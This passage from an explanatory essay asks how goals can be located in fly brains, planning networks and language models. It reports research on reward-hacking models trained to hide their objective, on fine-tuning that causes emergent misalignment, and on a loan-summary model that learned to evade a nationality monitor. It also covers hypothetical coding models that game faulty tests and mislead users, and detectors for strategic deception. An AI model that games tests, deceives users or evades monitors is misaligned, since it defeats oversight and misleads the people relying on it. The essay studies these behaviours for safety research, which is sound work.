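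A third type of neuron, PFL3, compares the fly's heading with its goal. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, published in 2021, had proposed from the wiring that these neurons might turn the fly towards a goal. They receive the compass signal in one region and the FC2 signal in another, and send their output to the neurons that steer. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) modelled the comparison in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*. In their model, the PFL3 neurons that turn the fly right receive a copy of its heading shifted 67.5° to the right, and those that turn it left receive a copy shifted 67.5° to the left. Each group fires more when its shifted heading is closer to the goal.

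Suppose a fly is facing north, at 0°, and its goal is at 30°, to the right. The shifted headings are at 67.5° and −67.5°, which are 37.5° and 97.5° from the goal. The right-turning group fires more, so the fly turns right. Once it faces 30°, both shifted headings are 67.5° from the goal, so the two groups fire equally and the fly stops turning.

The groups would also balance if the fly faced exactly away from its goal, so in principle it could get stuck there. Westeinde and colleagues found that flies turn quickly in that position, probably because of a related type of neuron, PFL2. These neurons are most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and activating them made flies turn. Earlier work on the wiring had suggested that PFL2 neurons might speed up forward walking, but when the researchers activated them in flies that were walking forward, the flies stepped backwards.

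The wiring therefore showed where the fly could compare its heading with its goal, but was a less reliable guide to what each type of neuron does. Recordings identified which signal stayed at the goal direction and showed that single PFL3 neurons respond to both heading and goal. Interventions showed that these signals steer the fly. In a final experiment, Mussells Pires and colleagues trained flies to remember the direction of the wind, using six directions. Flies with roughly 10 of their 24 PFL3 neurons silenced could return to about one fewer of these directions than control flies, close to what the team's model predicted.

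The fly may not store its goal in the FC2 signal. The patch of FC2 activity sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term direction didn't seem to change, so the memory could be elsewhere, such as in the strengths of synapses. Someone who recorded only FC2 activity might wrongly conclude that the fly's goal had changed.

The signal also shows where a fly is trying to go, but not why. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) let flies walk in the dark through a virtual corridor that smelled of cider vinegar. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving the odour and coming back. When a fly was outside, its FC2 activity pointed towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. Silencing FC2 neurons made flies worse at following the corridor. In another experiment, the team removed the corridor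 while flies were outside it, and the flies kept heading in the direction that had previously led back to it.

Siliciano and colleagues think a fly uses the odour to find its source, rather than having the odour as its ultimate goal. That is plausible for a hungry fly and a food smell, but the FC2 signal would point to the edge whether the fly's goal was the source or the odour itself. We therefore can't use the signal to tell whether the larva from earlier wants food or only more of the odour.

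### Networks that plan in a puzzle

Some artificial networks come fairly close to the fly standard. In the puzzle game *Sokoban*, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how moves change the board.

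The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had done most of the computation needed to predict the moves. The decoded directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one or sent the box to a different target. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

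To test whether the plans mattered, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activations so that squares on the short route represented "never" and a square at the start of the long route represented the direction to take. Changing the player's own route this way made the network solve the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Changing a box's route worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. Changes of a similar size in random directions worked in about a third of cases or fewer.

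Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of the same type and could read its plans without probes. The network's activations include 96 channels, each with one value for every square of the board. In one channel, for example, a high value means that a box on that square will move right. The researchers identified 59 channels that represent routes. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of route channels does not fully explain this difference, because erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still reduced the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

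The weights between these channels show how the network builds a route. In a simplified case, a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row, so the box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. One set of weights starts a "push right" signal at the box and copies it forward, from column 2 to column 3. Another set starts at the target and copies the signal backward, from column 5 to column 4, and the two halves meet. A wall in the way produces a negative value, which the same weights carry back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets another route replace it.

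Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and the signal for a long route could fade on much bigger ones. They multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, and the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found similar weights in four other networks they had trained separately, so the network's method doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run.

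These networks do well on encoding and comparison. A few channels mostly mark the target squares, and the network plans by connecting the boxes' current positions to those targets. It also copes with new starting points, including levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear partway through.

Redirection is less clear, because the interventions changed the network's route but not its goal. Bush and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the network still finished the level. A closer equivalent of the fly experiment would be to alter the channels that mark targets so that they marked an empty square, and see whether the network pushed a box there. This matters because a system can plan well towards the wrong goal. The *CoinRun* agent might have represented good routes to the right-hand end of each level internally, and altering them would have shown that it used them, but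 not whether its goal was the coin.

### A language model in a maze

A *Sokoban* network's plans are much easier to find because its activations form a grid that matches the game's grid, a layout that language models lack. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI released for download, as it moved through mazes drawn in text, with symbols for the model's position, the goal, walls and open squares. They prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time.

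In the smallest mazes, of 7 by 7 squares, 97 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent in the largest, of 15 by 15. The model also made more mistakes when there were more walls. Reflecting or rotating the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance, so unlike the *CoinRun* agent, it wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

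Next they added keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. Another set of mazes had two equally short routes, with a key on one. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half expected if the key had no effect on its route.

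From these runs alone, one might suspect that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt also explained how to pick up keys and open doors, even in mazes without a door, which may have made the key seem relevant.

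To see what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was the model's position, the goal, a wall or open space. Small neural networks used as probes were right about 70 per cent of the time overall. On 11-by-11 mazes their accuracy was 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for linear probes. The neural-network probes were good at locating the general area of the goal but often marked several neighbouring squares as well. Even in the largest mazes, their top prediction was less than two steps from the true position on average.

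The gap between the two kinds of probe could mean that the model stores the maze in a complicated form, or that the complex probes computed part of the answer themselves, as the most complicated maps did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The prompt contained the whole maze, so it is unsurprising that the activations held some trace of the goal's position. The probes also don't show that the model used this information.

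The researchers therefore asked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps. If the goal is directly above the model, moving left is a mistake in the real maze. But if the decoded map puts the goal up and to the left, the move fits the model's apparent belief about where the goal is. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9 per cent of its mistakes in the real maze. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors came from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

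This is a sensible way to separate belief from desire, but the evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. On average, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real maze, slightly more than fitted the decoded map. Of the moves that didn't fit the map, 61 to 87 per cent were correct in the real maze, depending on its size, so the model must often have had better information than the probes recovered. The fit improved when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also gives each move more chances to count as correct.

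They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves all at once. The best decoder identified the next move 66.5 per cent of the time after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 41.5 per cent before. Longer sequences were harder to decode, and the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases using activations from before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1 per cent of the time, though a decoder could beat that partly by learning which moves tend to follow one another. The activations seem to contain a rough plan, but a much less detailed one than in the *Sokoban* networks.

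In their last experiment, Arghal and colleagues used activation patching between pairs of 7-by-7 mazes that differed in the position of either the model or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only when applied at the text of the maze or just before the model gave its answer. In a control where both mazes had the same optimal move, patching left the model's move unchanged all 144 times.

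The researchers think the relevant information is spread over many layers. They may be right, but the successful patches are hard to interpret. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is close to giving the model a different maze, and replacing the activations just before the answer may only copy a move the model has already selected. Neither patch is much like moving the fly's goal while its compass stays the same.

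GPT-OSS-20B passes the encoding test only roughly. Probes could estimate the distance to the goal to within about three steps, but the researchers did not identify a part of the model that works out the distance or uses it to choose a move. The patching result is weak evidence of redirection. The model's best result is on new starting points, at least when it can see the whole maze. When the researchers hid the squares it hadn't yet reached, it ran into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more capable model, also returned to dead ends, so the problem may be poor exploration skills rather than the lack of a goal.

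### Finding an objective that someone has hidden

In the maze study, the goal was written in the prompt. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), investigators had the harder task of discovering the goal themselves. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a language model to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. They gave it invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid admitting what it was doing.

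The model also exploited flaws that it had only read about. This is good evidence that it had learned something more general than a list of habits, because practice at adding chocolate to recipes would not by itself lead a model to exploit a different flaw.

Four teams who didn't know about the hidden objective then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

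This suggests that greater access helps, but it doesn't show which kind, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. That team's failure could also partly reflect its choices or bad luck. The training data were unusually informative too, since they included documents that openly described the flaws. If the coding model had come to care only about passing tests, its training data might contain no description of that goal.

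In the audit, unlike the other experiments, the researchers knew the right answer and could check whether each team had found it. But a team could name the objective correctly without finding any signal that passed the four tests, for example by inferring the objective from the documents and confirming it by watching what the model did.

| | Fly holding a direction | *Sokoban* networks | GPT-OSS-20B in a maze | Model with a hidden objective |
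|---|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers knew the goal | From the direction the fly kept | From the rules of the game | They wrote it in the prompt | They trained it into the model |
| Encoding | FC2 activity stays on the goal when the heading changes | Some channels mark targets, and others mark routes | Probes find the goal's approximate position | Teams had to name the objective, not locate a signal |
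| Comparison | PFL3 neurons combine heading and goal | Routes grow from boxes and targets until they meet | Probes can estimate distance, but the mechanism is unknown | Outside the scope of the audit |
| Redirection | Activating two places gave headings 166° apart | Interventions changed the route, not the goal | Worked only with every layer patched | Outside the scope of the audit |
| New starting points | Flies turned to the new heading from different directions | Worked on new levels, and on a much larger one after a change to the weights | Worked when the whole maze was visible | The model exploited flaws it had only read about |

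The fly researchers had much less access than the others but could make a more precise prediction. They knew how positions in the FC2 row corresponded to directions, so before switching on the laser they could predict roughly how far a fly would turn. Researchers have no comparable map of a language model's goals.

A similar experiment on the coding model would begin with a faulty test. The researchers would change only the activations they thought represented the result the model was working towards, and predict whether it would object to the test or write a program to satisfy it. They would also have to check that the change hadn't stopped the model from noticing the fault.

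## Is a language model's goal in its weights, its activations or its prompt?

In the maze experiment, GPT-OSS-20B headed for a square because researchers had marked it as the goal in the prompt. The weights contained no record of the maze, but a model with random weights could not have used the prompt. The activations, which depend on both the weights and the prompt, produced each move. So it is hard to say which of the three contains the goal, partly because the question can mean several things.

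### What the question may mean

Suppose a taxi driver is taking a passenger to the station. Activity in the driver's brain keeps him heading there now. He takes on destinations like this one because of habits and skills he had before the passenger got in. The passenger wants to get to the station, but the driver may only want the fare.

The coding model's activations produce each edit, so they make a goal present at a given moment. Its weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so they store any general tendency to adopt such goals. It is harder to say whether the goal belongs to the model, a single conversation, a character the model is playing, or a larger agent that includes tools and a written memory. For example, when a model writes a story about a burglar who wants jewels, few people would say that the model wants them.

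A run can be replayed exactly from the weights and the context, so software can delete the activations when a user closes a conversation, keep the text, and recalculate the activations when the user comes back. If the model had a goal in that conversation, it will have it again, even though only the weights and the text were kept in between. The activations are the immediate cause of what the model does, but they add no information beyond the weights and the text.

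### Changing aims by changing weights

The best evidence for locating goals in the weights comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for code, each paired with an insecure program. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The original model did not answer the same questions this way, so the difference must come from the weights.

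Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on the bad car advice gave ideas such as robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

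They also used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers. In the other experiments, GPT-4o might have picked up a malicious attitude from the wording of the examples, because a language model told to be wrong had written them. A reward is only a number, so copied wording can't explain why o3-mini also became misaligned in several of the subjects they tried.

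The effect varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside each dataset. They scored each change as a fraction of the largest increase possible:

score = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

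If a model deceived users in 20 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning and 60 per cent afterwards, its score for deception would be the rise divided by the largest possible rise, or 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, the most affected model, and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers trained the models on the same prompts with harmless answers, the models barely changed. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method could adjust attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The exact ranking is uncertain, since the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, and Ministral-3-14B also lost some of its general ability.

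These experiments show that weights can store a tendency that affects answers to many different prompts, but not that the tendency is a goal. Suggesting a bank robbery takes one reply, and the tests did not obstruct the model to see whether it would try something else. A single new goal also doesn't explain the results well. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight questions most researchers use, and found that 68 per cent of the pairs differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of bad behaviour.

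A new goal that had become deeply established might be hard to remove. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery and attributes most of it to differences in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equal, further training could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. Quick recovery is therefore weak evidence that the original change was superficial.

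### Adding a vector to the activations

Researchers can also change what a model does without changing its weights. In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues gave language models lists of word pairs, such as words and their opposites, and extracted a pattern of activations that the lists produced. They then added this pattern, which they called a function vector, to a model's activations as it processed a new word without any examples. If the pattern came from lists of opposites, the model tended to give the new word's opposite.

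A persona vector does the same for a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can construct one from only a description of the trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) uses vectors for roles, which researchers compute by subtracting a model's activations as its default assistant from its activations when it plays the role.

For example, suppose two units have average activations of 1 and 2 for the default assistant, and 3 and 1 when the model plays a harsh critic. The critic vector is the difference, (2, −1). If the units are at 2 and 2 on a new prompt, adding half the vector moves them to 3 and 1.5, which should make the model more critical, while subtracting the vector should make it less critical.

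Adding a vector might change how a model talks without changing what it pursues. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) distinguishes these effects by scoring a model's language and its choices separately. In the Dictator Game, for example, the model chooses how much of a sum of money to share. If adding a generosity vector made the model sound more generous but share no more money, the vector would have changed only its style.

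Wang and colleagues used activations to find out how fine-tuning had made their models malicious. They used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, then selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training. They added each of these to the original model and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

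Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, so a change in activations can cause misalignment without a change in weights. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment, which suggests that the fine-tuned weights produce it at least partly through this feature.

But the toxic persona feature isn't a goal signal like the fly's. Adding it made the model suggest illegal actions more often but didn't make it make more factual errors, though adding other features could. Nobody has shown that the feature represents an outcome the model is trying to reach.

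A vector may also have a different effect in another model, even if both were fine-tuned from the same model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and calculated a "misalignment direction" for each. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.28 per cent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also cites a proof that steering vectors are non-identifiable, meaning that more than one vector can fit the evidence. A vector that changes a model's behaviour may therefore not be the one the model ordinarily uses.

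### Goals written in the text

The easiest way to give a language model a goal is to write it in the prompt. A company could run a negotiation between two copies of one model, telling one to get the lowest price and the other to get the highest. The copies have the same weights, so their opposite aims must come from their prompts. This resembles the three video games that ran on identical chip wiring. But the weights also have some influence of their own, as when GPT-OSS-20B picked up keys that its task did not require.

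Text has an even larger role in language agents, such as the party planner described earlier, which combine a language model with a written memory and the ability to act. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the planner, the program records what the character observes as sentences in a file. The language model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the important ones, and writes a plan for the next day. The program adds the plan to the file and uses it to choose the character's actions. On their account, the best candidate for the character's desire is the stored sentence that states its goal.

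The text is a better guide to this agent's goals than the weights are. If someone replaced the language model with a different one of similar ability, the character would probably go on planning the party. If someone instead changed the goal in the text to preventing the party, the character would probably start trying to prevent it, with no change to the weights.

But the sentence has an effect only because the program keeps supplying it to the model and the model learned in training to act on such sentences. If the program stopped retrieving it, the goal would still be in the file, but the character might never mention the party again. Finding a written goal is therefore a reason to test whether the agent has that goal, but it doesn't prove that the agent does.

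### Swapping weights, prompts and activations

Researchers could separate the contributions of weights and prompts by pairing each set of weights with each prompt. Suppose developers train version A of the coding model only on sound tests and reward version B for passing faulty tests as well. They prompt each version to write a correct program in one run and to make every test pass in another. Every task includes a faulty test, and the developers record whether the model objects to it or writes a program to satisfy it. The table shows four of the possible patterns.

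| A, asked for a correct program | A, asked to pass tests | B, asked for a correct program | B, asked to pass tests | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Satisfies | Objects | Satisfies | The prompt decides, and both versions follow it |
| Objects | Objects | Satisfies | Satisfies | The difference in weights decides |
| Objects | Satisfies | Satisfies | Satisfies | Either the second prompt or B's weights are enough |
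| Objects | Objects | Objects | Satisfies | It takes both B's weights and the second prompt |

Even if the prompt decided every case, the weights would still matter, because both versions would have learned to follow instructions. The swap can reveal only the effects of differences between them.

Real results would be rates, which may not split into separate contributions from the weights and the prompt. For example, version A might satisfy the faulty test 5 per cent of the time when asked for a correct program and 85 per cent when asked to pass the tests, while version B might do so 65 and 95 per cent of the time. Changing the prompt then adds 80 percentage points for A but only 30 for B. Switching from A's weights to B's adds 60 points with the first prompt and 10 with the second. No single figure describes how much of the goal comes from the prompt, because the effects of the prompt and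 the weights depend on each other.

Dubiński and colleagues found a case where harmful behaviour depended on the combination of weights and prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming. With no system prompt, fewer than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. They then added a system prompt telling the model to answer in a template laid out like computer code. Misaligned answers rose to 22.3 per cent for the mixture with 20 per cent insecure code, and to 25.0 per cent for the mixture with 90 per cent.

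The template apparently triggered a tendency that training had stored in the weights. It contains no harmful request, so it did not supply a malicious aim as an instruction would. Someone who tested the model only without a system prompt would have concluded that the tendency wasn't there. The team found the same pattern when it tried to repair models trained only on insecure code. Even after 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the models were still misaligned when the prompt contained cues related to code.

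The form of a trigger may matter more than its meaning. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues added a prompt to the harmful training data that made the behaviour seem acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The models then behaved well without that prompt, but similar prompts could set off the bad behaviour even if they meant the opposite. Li and colleagues changed how harmful a model's answers were by adding a few random word fragments to the end of a question. In cases like these, we could not tell from the prompt what the model will pursue.

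As a third test, developers could run version A with each prompt, pause both runs before the model starts to edit the program, and copy some activations from the run with the "pass the tests" prompt into the other. If the model then satisfied the faulty test even though its prompt still asked for a correct program, the copied activations would carry the difference between the two aims.

As in the maze study, the researchers might only have copied a decision the model had already made. They could check this by copying the same activations into a run on a different program with a different faulty test. If the activations represented the aim of passing tests, the model should write whatever program satisfied the new test. If the activations held only the edits for the old test, the model should fail or write something irrelevant.

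The change might also outlast the copied activations. Suppose the model's first sentence after the swap is "I'll get all the tests to pass." That sentence becomes part of the context and could keep the model pursuing the new aim after the researchers stop interfering. To test this, they could delete the sentence and let the model continue. If the model returned to its original aim, the text would have been sustaining the new one.

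Developers could also copy activations from version B into version A. If A then behaved like B, A's weights would already be able to act on the changes training had made to B's activations. Wang and colleagues found something similar when the original GPT-4o responded to the toxic persona feature, which had become more active in the fine-tuned models.

### What has the goal?

None of these swaps shows whether the goal belongs to the model or to a character it is playing. Suppose the system prompt tells the coding model that it is Max, a contractor who will do anything to have the tests passing by Friday, and the model writes code that passes a faulty test. Perhaps Max wants the tests to pass and the model is only playing him, or perhaps there is no useful difference between the two.

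Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. An honest human player picks an object at the start. If a language model plays and we repeatedly regenerate its final answer, it may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers. In that case no single object had been fixed, and the character who claimed to have one in mind was one of several that could have fitted the conversation.

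Researchers could test for a settled goal in the same way. They could stop the coding model halfway through a task and run it from that point 100 times. If the model objected to a faulty test in 98 of the runs, it would be reasonable to say that it already had a goal. If it objected in about half of them and satisfied the test in the rest, it probably hadn't settled on either, whatever it went on to do in the original run.

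Chalmers, who proposed the "thought log", has also asked what we are talking to when we talk to a language model, and he looks for an answer at the level of a particular conversation instead of the model as a whole. This suits the two negotiators, since two conversations can have different goals even though one set of weights can't consistently want both the lowest and the highest price. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach to what ChatGPT wants, looking for the desires that best explain its behaviour. A wish to be helpful is a natural candidate because it would explain why ChatGPT writes a poem for one user and corrects a spreadsheet for another. On this approach, we should accept that ChatGPT is merely playing a helpful character only if that explains its behaviour better.

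A fourth group of researchers thinks that training selects a persona. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters, including malicious ones, from its early training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character, along with its other habits, because that character would be likely to give such advice. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah of Anthropic call a related account the persona selection model. On this view, the goal belongs to the persona, and the weights determine which persona usually appears.

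The written reasoning of o3-mini gives this some support. Before the harmful training, the model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Afterwards it sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona. But a model may mention a character without that character causing its behaviour.

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation. They used the original model's activations to measure how similar each test question was to the fine-tuning data, and found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to more similar questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

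Li and colleagues then made ordinary models misbehave in two other ways, by telling them to be evil and by showing them eight examples of evil answers. They correlated how harmful the answers were with how much the questions differed from the fine-tuning data. A correlation of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as the difference grew. Across four models, the average correlation was −0.745 for fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.082 for the instruction and +0.429 for the examples. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a general evil persona.

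This is good evidence against a complete switch, but it doesn't rule out personas. The instructed models had never trained on the insecure code, so there was little reason to expect their behaviour to depend on similarity to it. The average for the instruction also covers a wide range, from −0.663 in one model to +0.693 in another. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. A malicious persona that appeared mainly in contexts similar to the training data could produce the pattern Li and colleagues found.

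To decide between these accounts, researchers could look for questions that differ greatly from the training data but strongly suit the supposed character. For a model trained on insecure code, a request to write a villain's speech might be one. Such questions should often bring out the misbehaviour if a persona explains it, but not if similarity to the training data does. Domingues and colleagues say nobody can yet test the competing explanations of emergent misalignment against one another, because researchers have supported each one with different models, data and training methods.

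Experiments can also partly test whether a model is role-playing or sincerely has a goal. Smith and colleagues had Gemini play a secret service agent who lies to the President. When they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. They then used a system prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was very difficult to talk Gemini out of this, but not when the prompt told it to pretend to be Qwen. The researchers think Gemini was acting when it played the agent, but had probably come to believe it was Qwen when the prompt stated that it was.

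Researchers could run similar tests with Max. They could tell the coding model to stop playing him and see whether it then reported the faulty test. They could also have it play several other characters. If it satisfied faulty tests only as Max, the goal would belong to Max. If it also did so as a careful professor and as the default assistant, the goal would more plausibly belong to something all these characters share, such as the model.

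Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the results. A supporter of the role-play view and an interpretationist could both predict that the model will satisfy every faulty test until someone tells it to stop being Max. They might still disagree about whether the model wants the tests to pass, which depends on what "wanting" means.

### The same question about a fly

A fly has rough equivalents of all three locations. Its wiring lasts, like weights. The FC2 activity that represents its chosen direction is momentary, like activations. Its surroundings, such as the bright bar on the screen, provide input, like a prompt. The laser experiment resembled an activation swap, because it gave the fly a new direction without changing its wiring or surroundings.

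The comparison with the fly fails most clearly for the prompt, because nobody can give a fly a new goal by describing it. A bright bar shows a fly which way it is facing, but not which way to go. An odour can start a fly searching for food, but only because evolution and experience have already connected odours with food. A prompt can state a goal in words, so a language model can take on a goal that nobody has had before, such as replacing every third comment in a program with a line about penguins.

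The line between lasting and momentary states is also less sharp in a fly than in a language model. A fly's synapses can change while it pursues a goal, and hunger, which can last for hours, is neither part of the wiring diagram nor a brief pattern of firing. If a fly's neural activity stopped, no one could recalculate it from the wiring and a record of what the fly had seen.

It is much easier to say what has the goal in a fly than in a language model, because one brain controls one body and the fly isn't playing a character. One set of model weights may be running thousands of conversations at once, with a different goal in each.

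## How are claims about a model's intentions supported in practice?

Suppose the coding model writes a program that passes a faulty test and then tells the user that the program works. The model may have overlooked the fault, or it may be trying to mislead the user. To call the statement deceptive, we would have to show that the model believed the program didn't work, that it wanted the user to believe it did, and that it made the statement for that reason.

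Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined how anyone could show that a model is engaging in strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Developers want a detector for this because a model that knows when it is being tested could behave well until its release.

### From stick insects to poker players

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Mitchell and Thompson introduced for animals in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and it can't stop doing so. The next level is conditioned deception, in which an animal responds to a situation with an innate or learned behaviour. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, whether or not it needs to go out. The highest level is complex deception,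 in which the deceiver acts to affect someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent think his hand is strong, and he would not bother if the opponent had seen his cards.

A single episode of whining may not show whether a dog is acting from habit or trying to fool its owner. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is more likely acting from habit.

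The same distinction applies to AI models. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. That model is probably producing a trained response, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. The coding model's user could test for this by mentioning that she has already seen the program fail. If the model still claimed that the program worked, habit would be the more likely explanation. If it admitted the fault, it might have been tracking what she believed, or it might have accepted a correction.

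### Three ways to mislabel a lie

Smith and colleagues found that researchers often can't tell whether apparent deception is strategic. One reason is that a trained reflex can look like a plan. In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised loan applications, and a second copy read the summaries and made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor.

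The model might have planned to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. Researchers could look for evidence by telling the model that nobody is monitoring it. A model that had been hiding its reasons might then mention nationality, while a habit would probably continue unchanged.

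Role-play causes a different problem. In the test where Gemini plays a secret service agent, it tells the President that some documents are secure when its instructions imply that they may not be. The benchmark the scenario comes from would count this as dishonest. But Gemini also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When the researchers asked who would be most likely to write prompts like these, Gemini very often said an AI safety researcher, which it rarely said about prompts from real users. This suggests that Gemini can recognise the scenario as artificial, but it doesn't show that Gemini did so while playing the agent, since the question itself may have made it suspicious.

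Researchers can also mistake a changed belief for a lie. They often establish what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another. On that assumption, Gemini was lying when it called itself Qwen, but Smith and colleagues think the system prompt had probably changed its belief. Asking more questions may not settle such cases, because a model maintaining a lie would give the same answers as one that believed what it said.

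### Why a detector needs correct examples

These problems matter even to someone who only wants a working detector. Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labelled "deceptive", but 70 are role-play and only 30 contain strategic deception. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag those 30 and appear to miss the other 70. A probe that only recognised role-play would flag the 70, so it would score higher. Developers who chose the probe might then use it on a model that was strategically deceiving them without role-play, and the probe would miss it.

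Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might still work on strategic ones, but point out that nobody could confirm this without strategic cases to test it on. A company would also need that evidence before delaying a release because of the detector's alarm, particularly if the model's behaviour looked normal.

Even with correct labels, a probe may fail, because it can generalise only if something similar happens inside the model each time it deceives. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Some of its replies might be deceptive by any outside standard, but the program's internal workings would have nothing in common across those replies for a probe to detect.

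### Ways round the problem

Researchers can get better examples of deception from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute that it was deceptive. The most sophisticated deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025 involved written reasoning. But labels based on written reasoning would count every unwritten deception as honest. A detector tested on these labels might only recognise words about deceiving people, and would miss a model that had learned not to write such things down.

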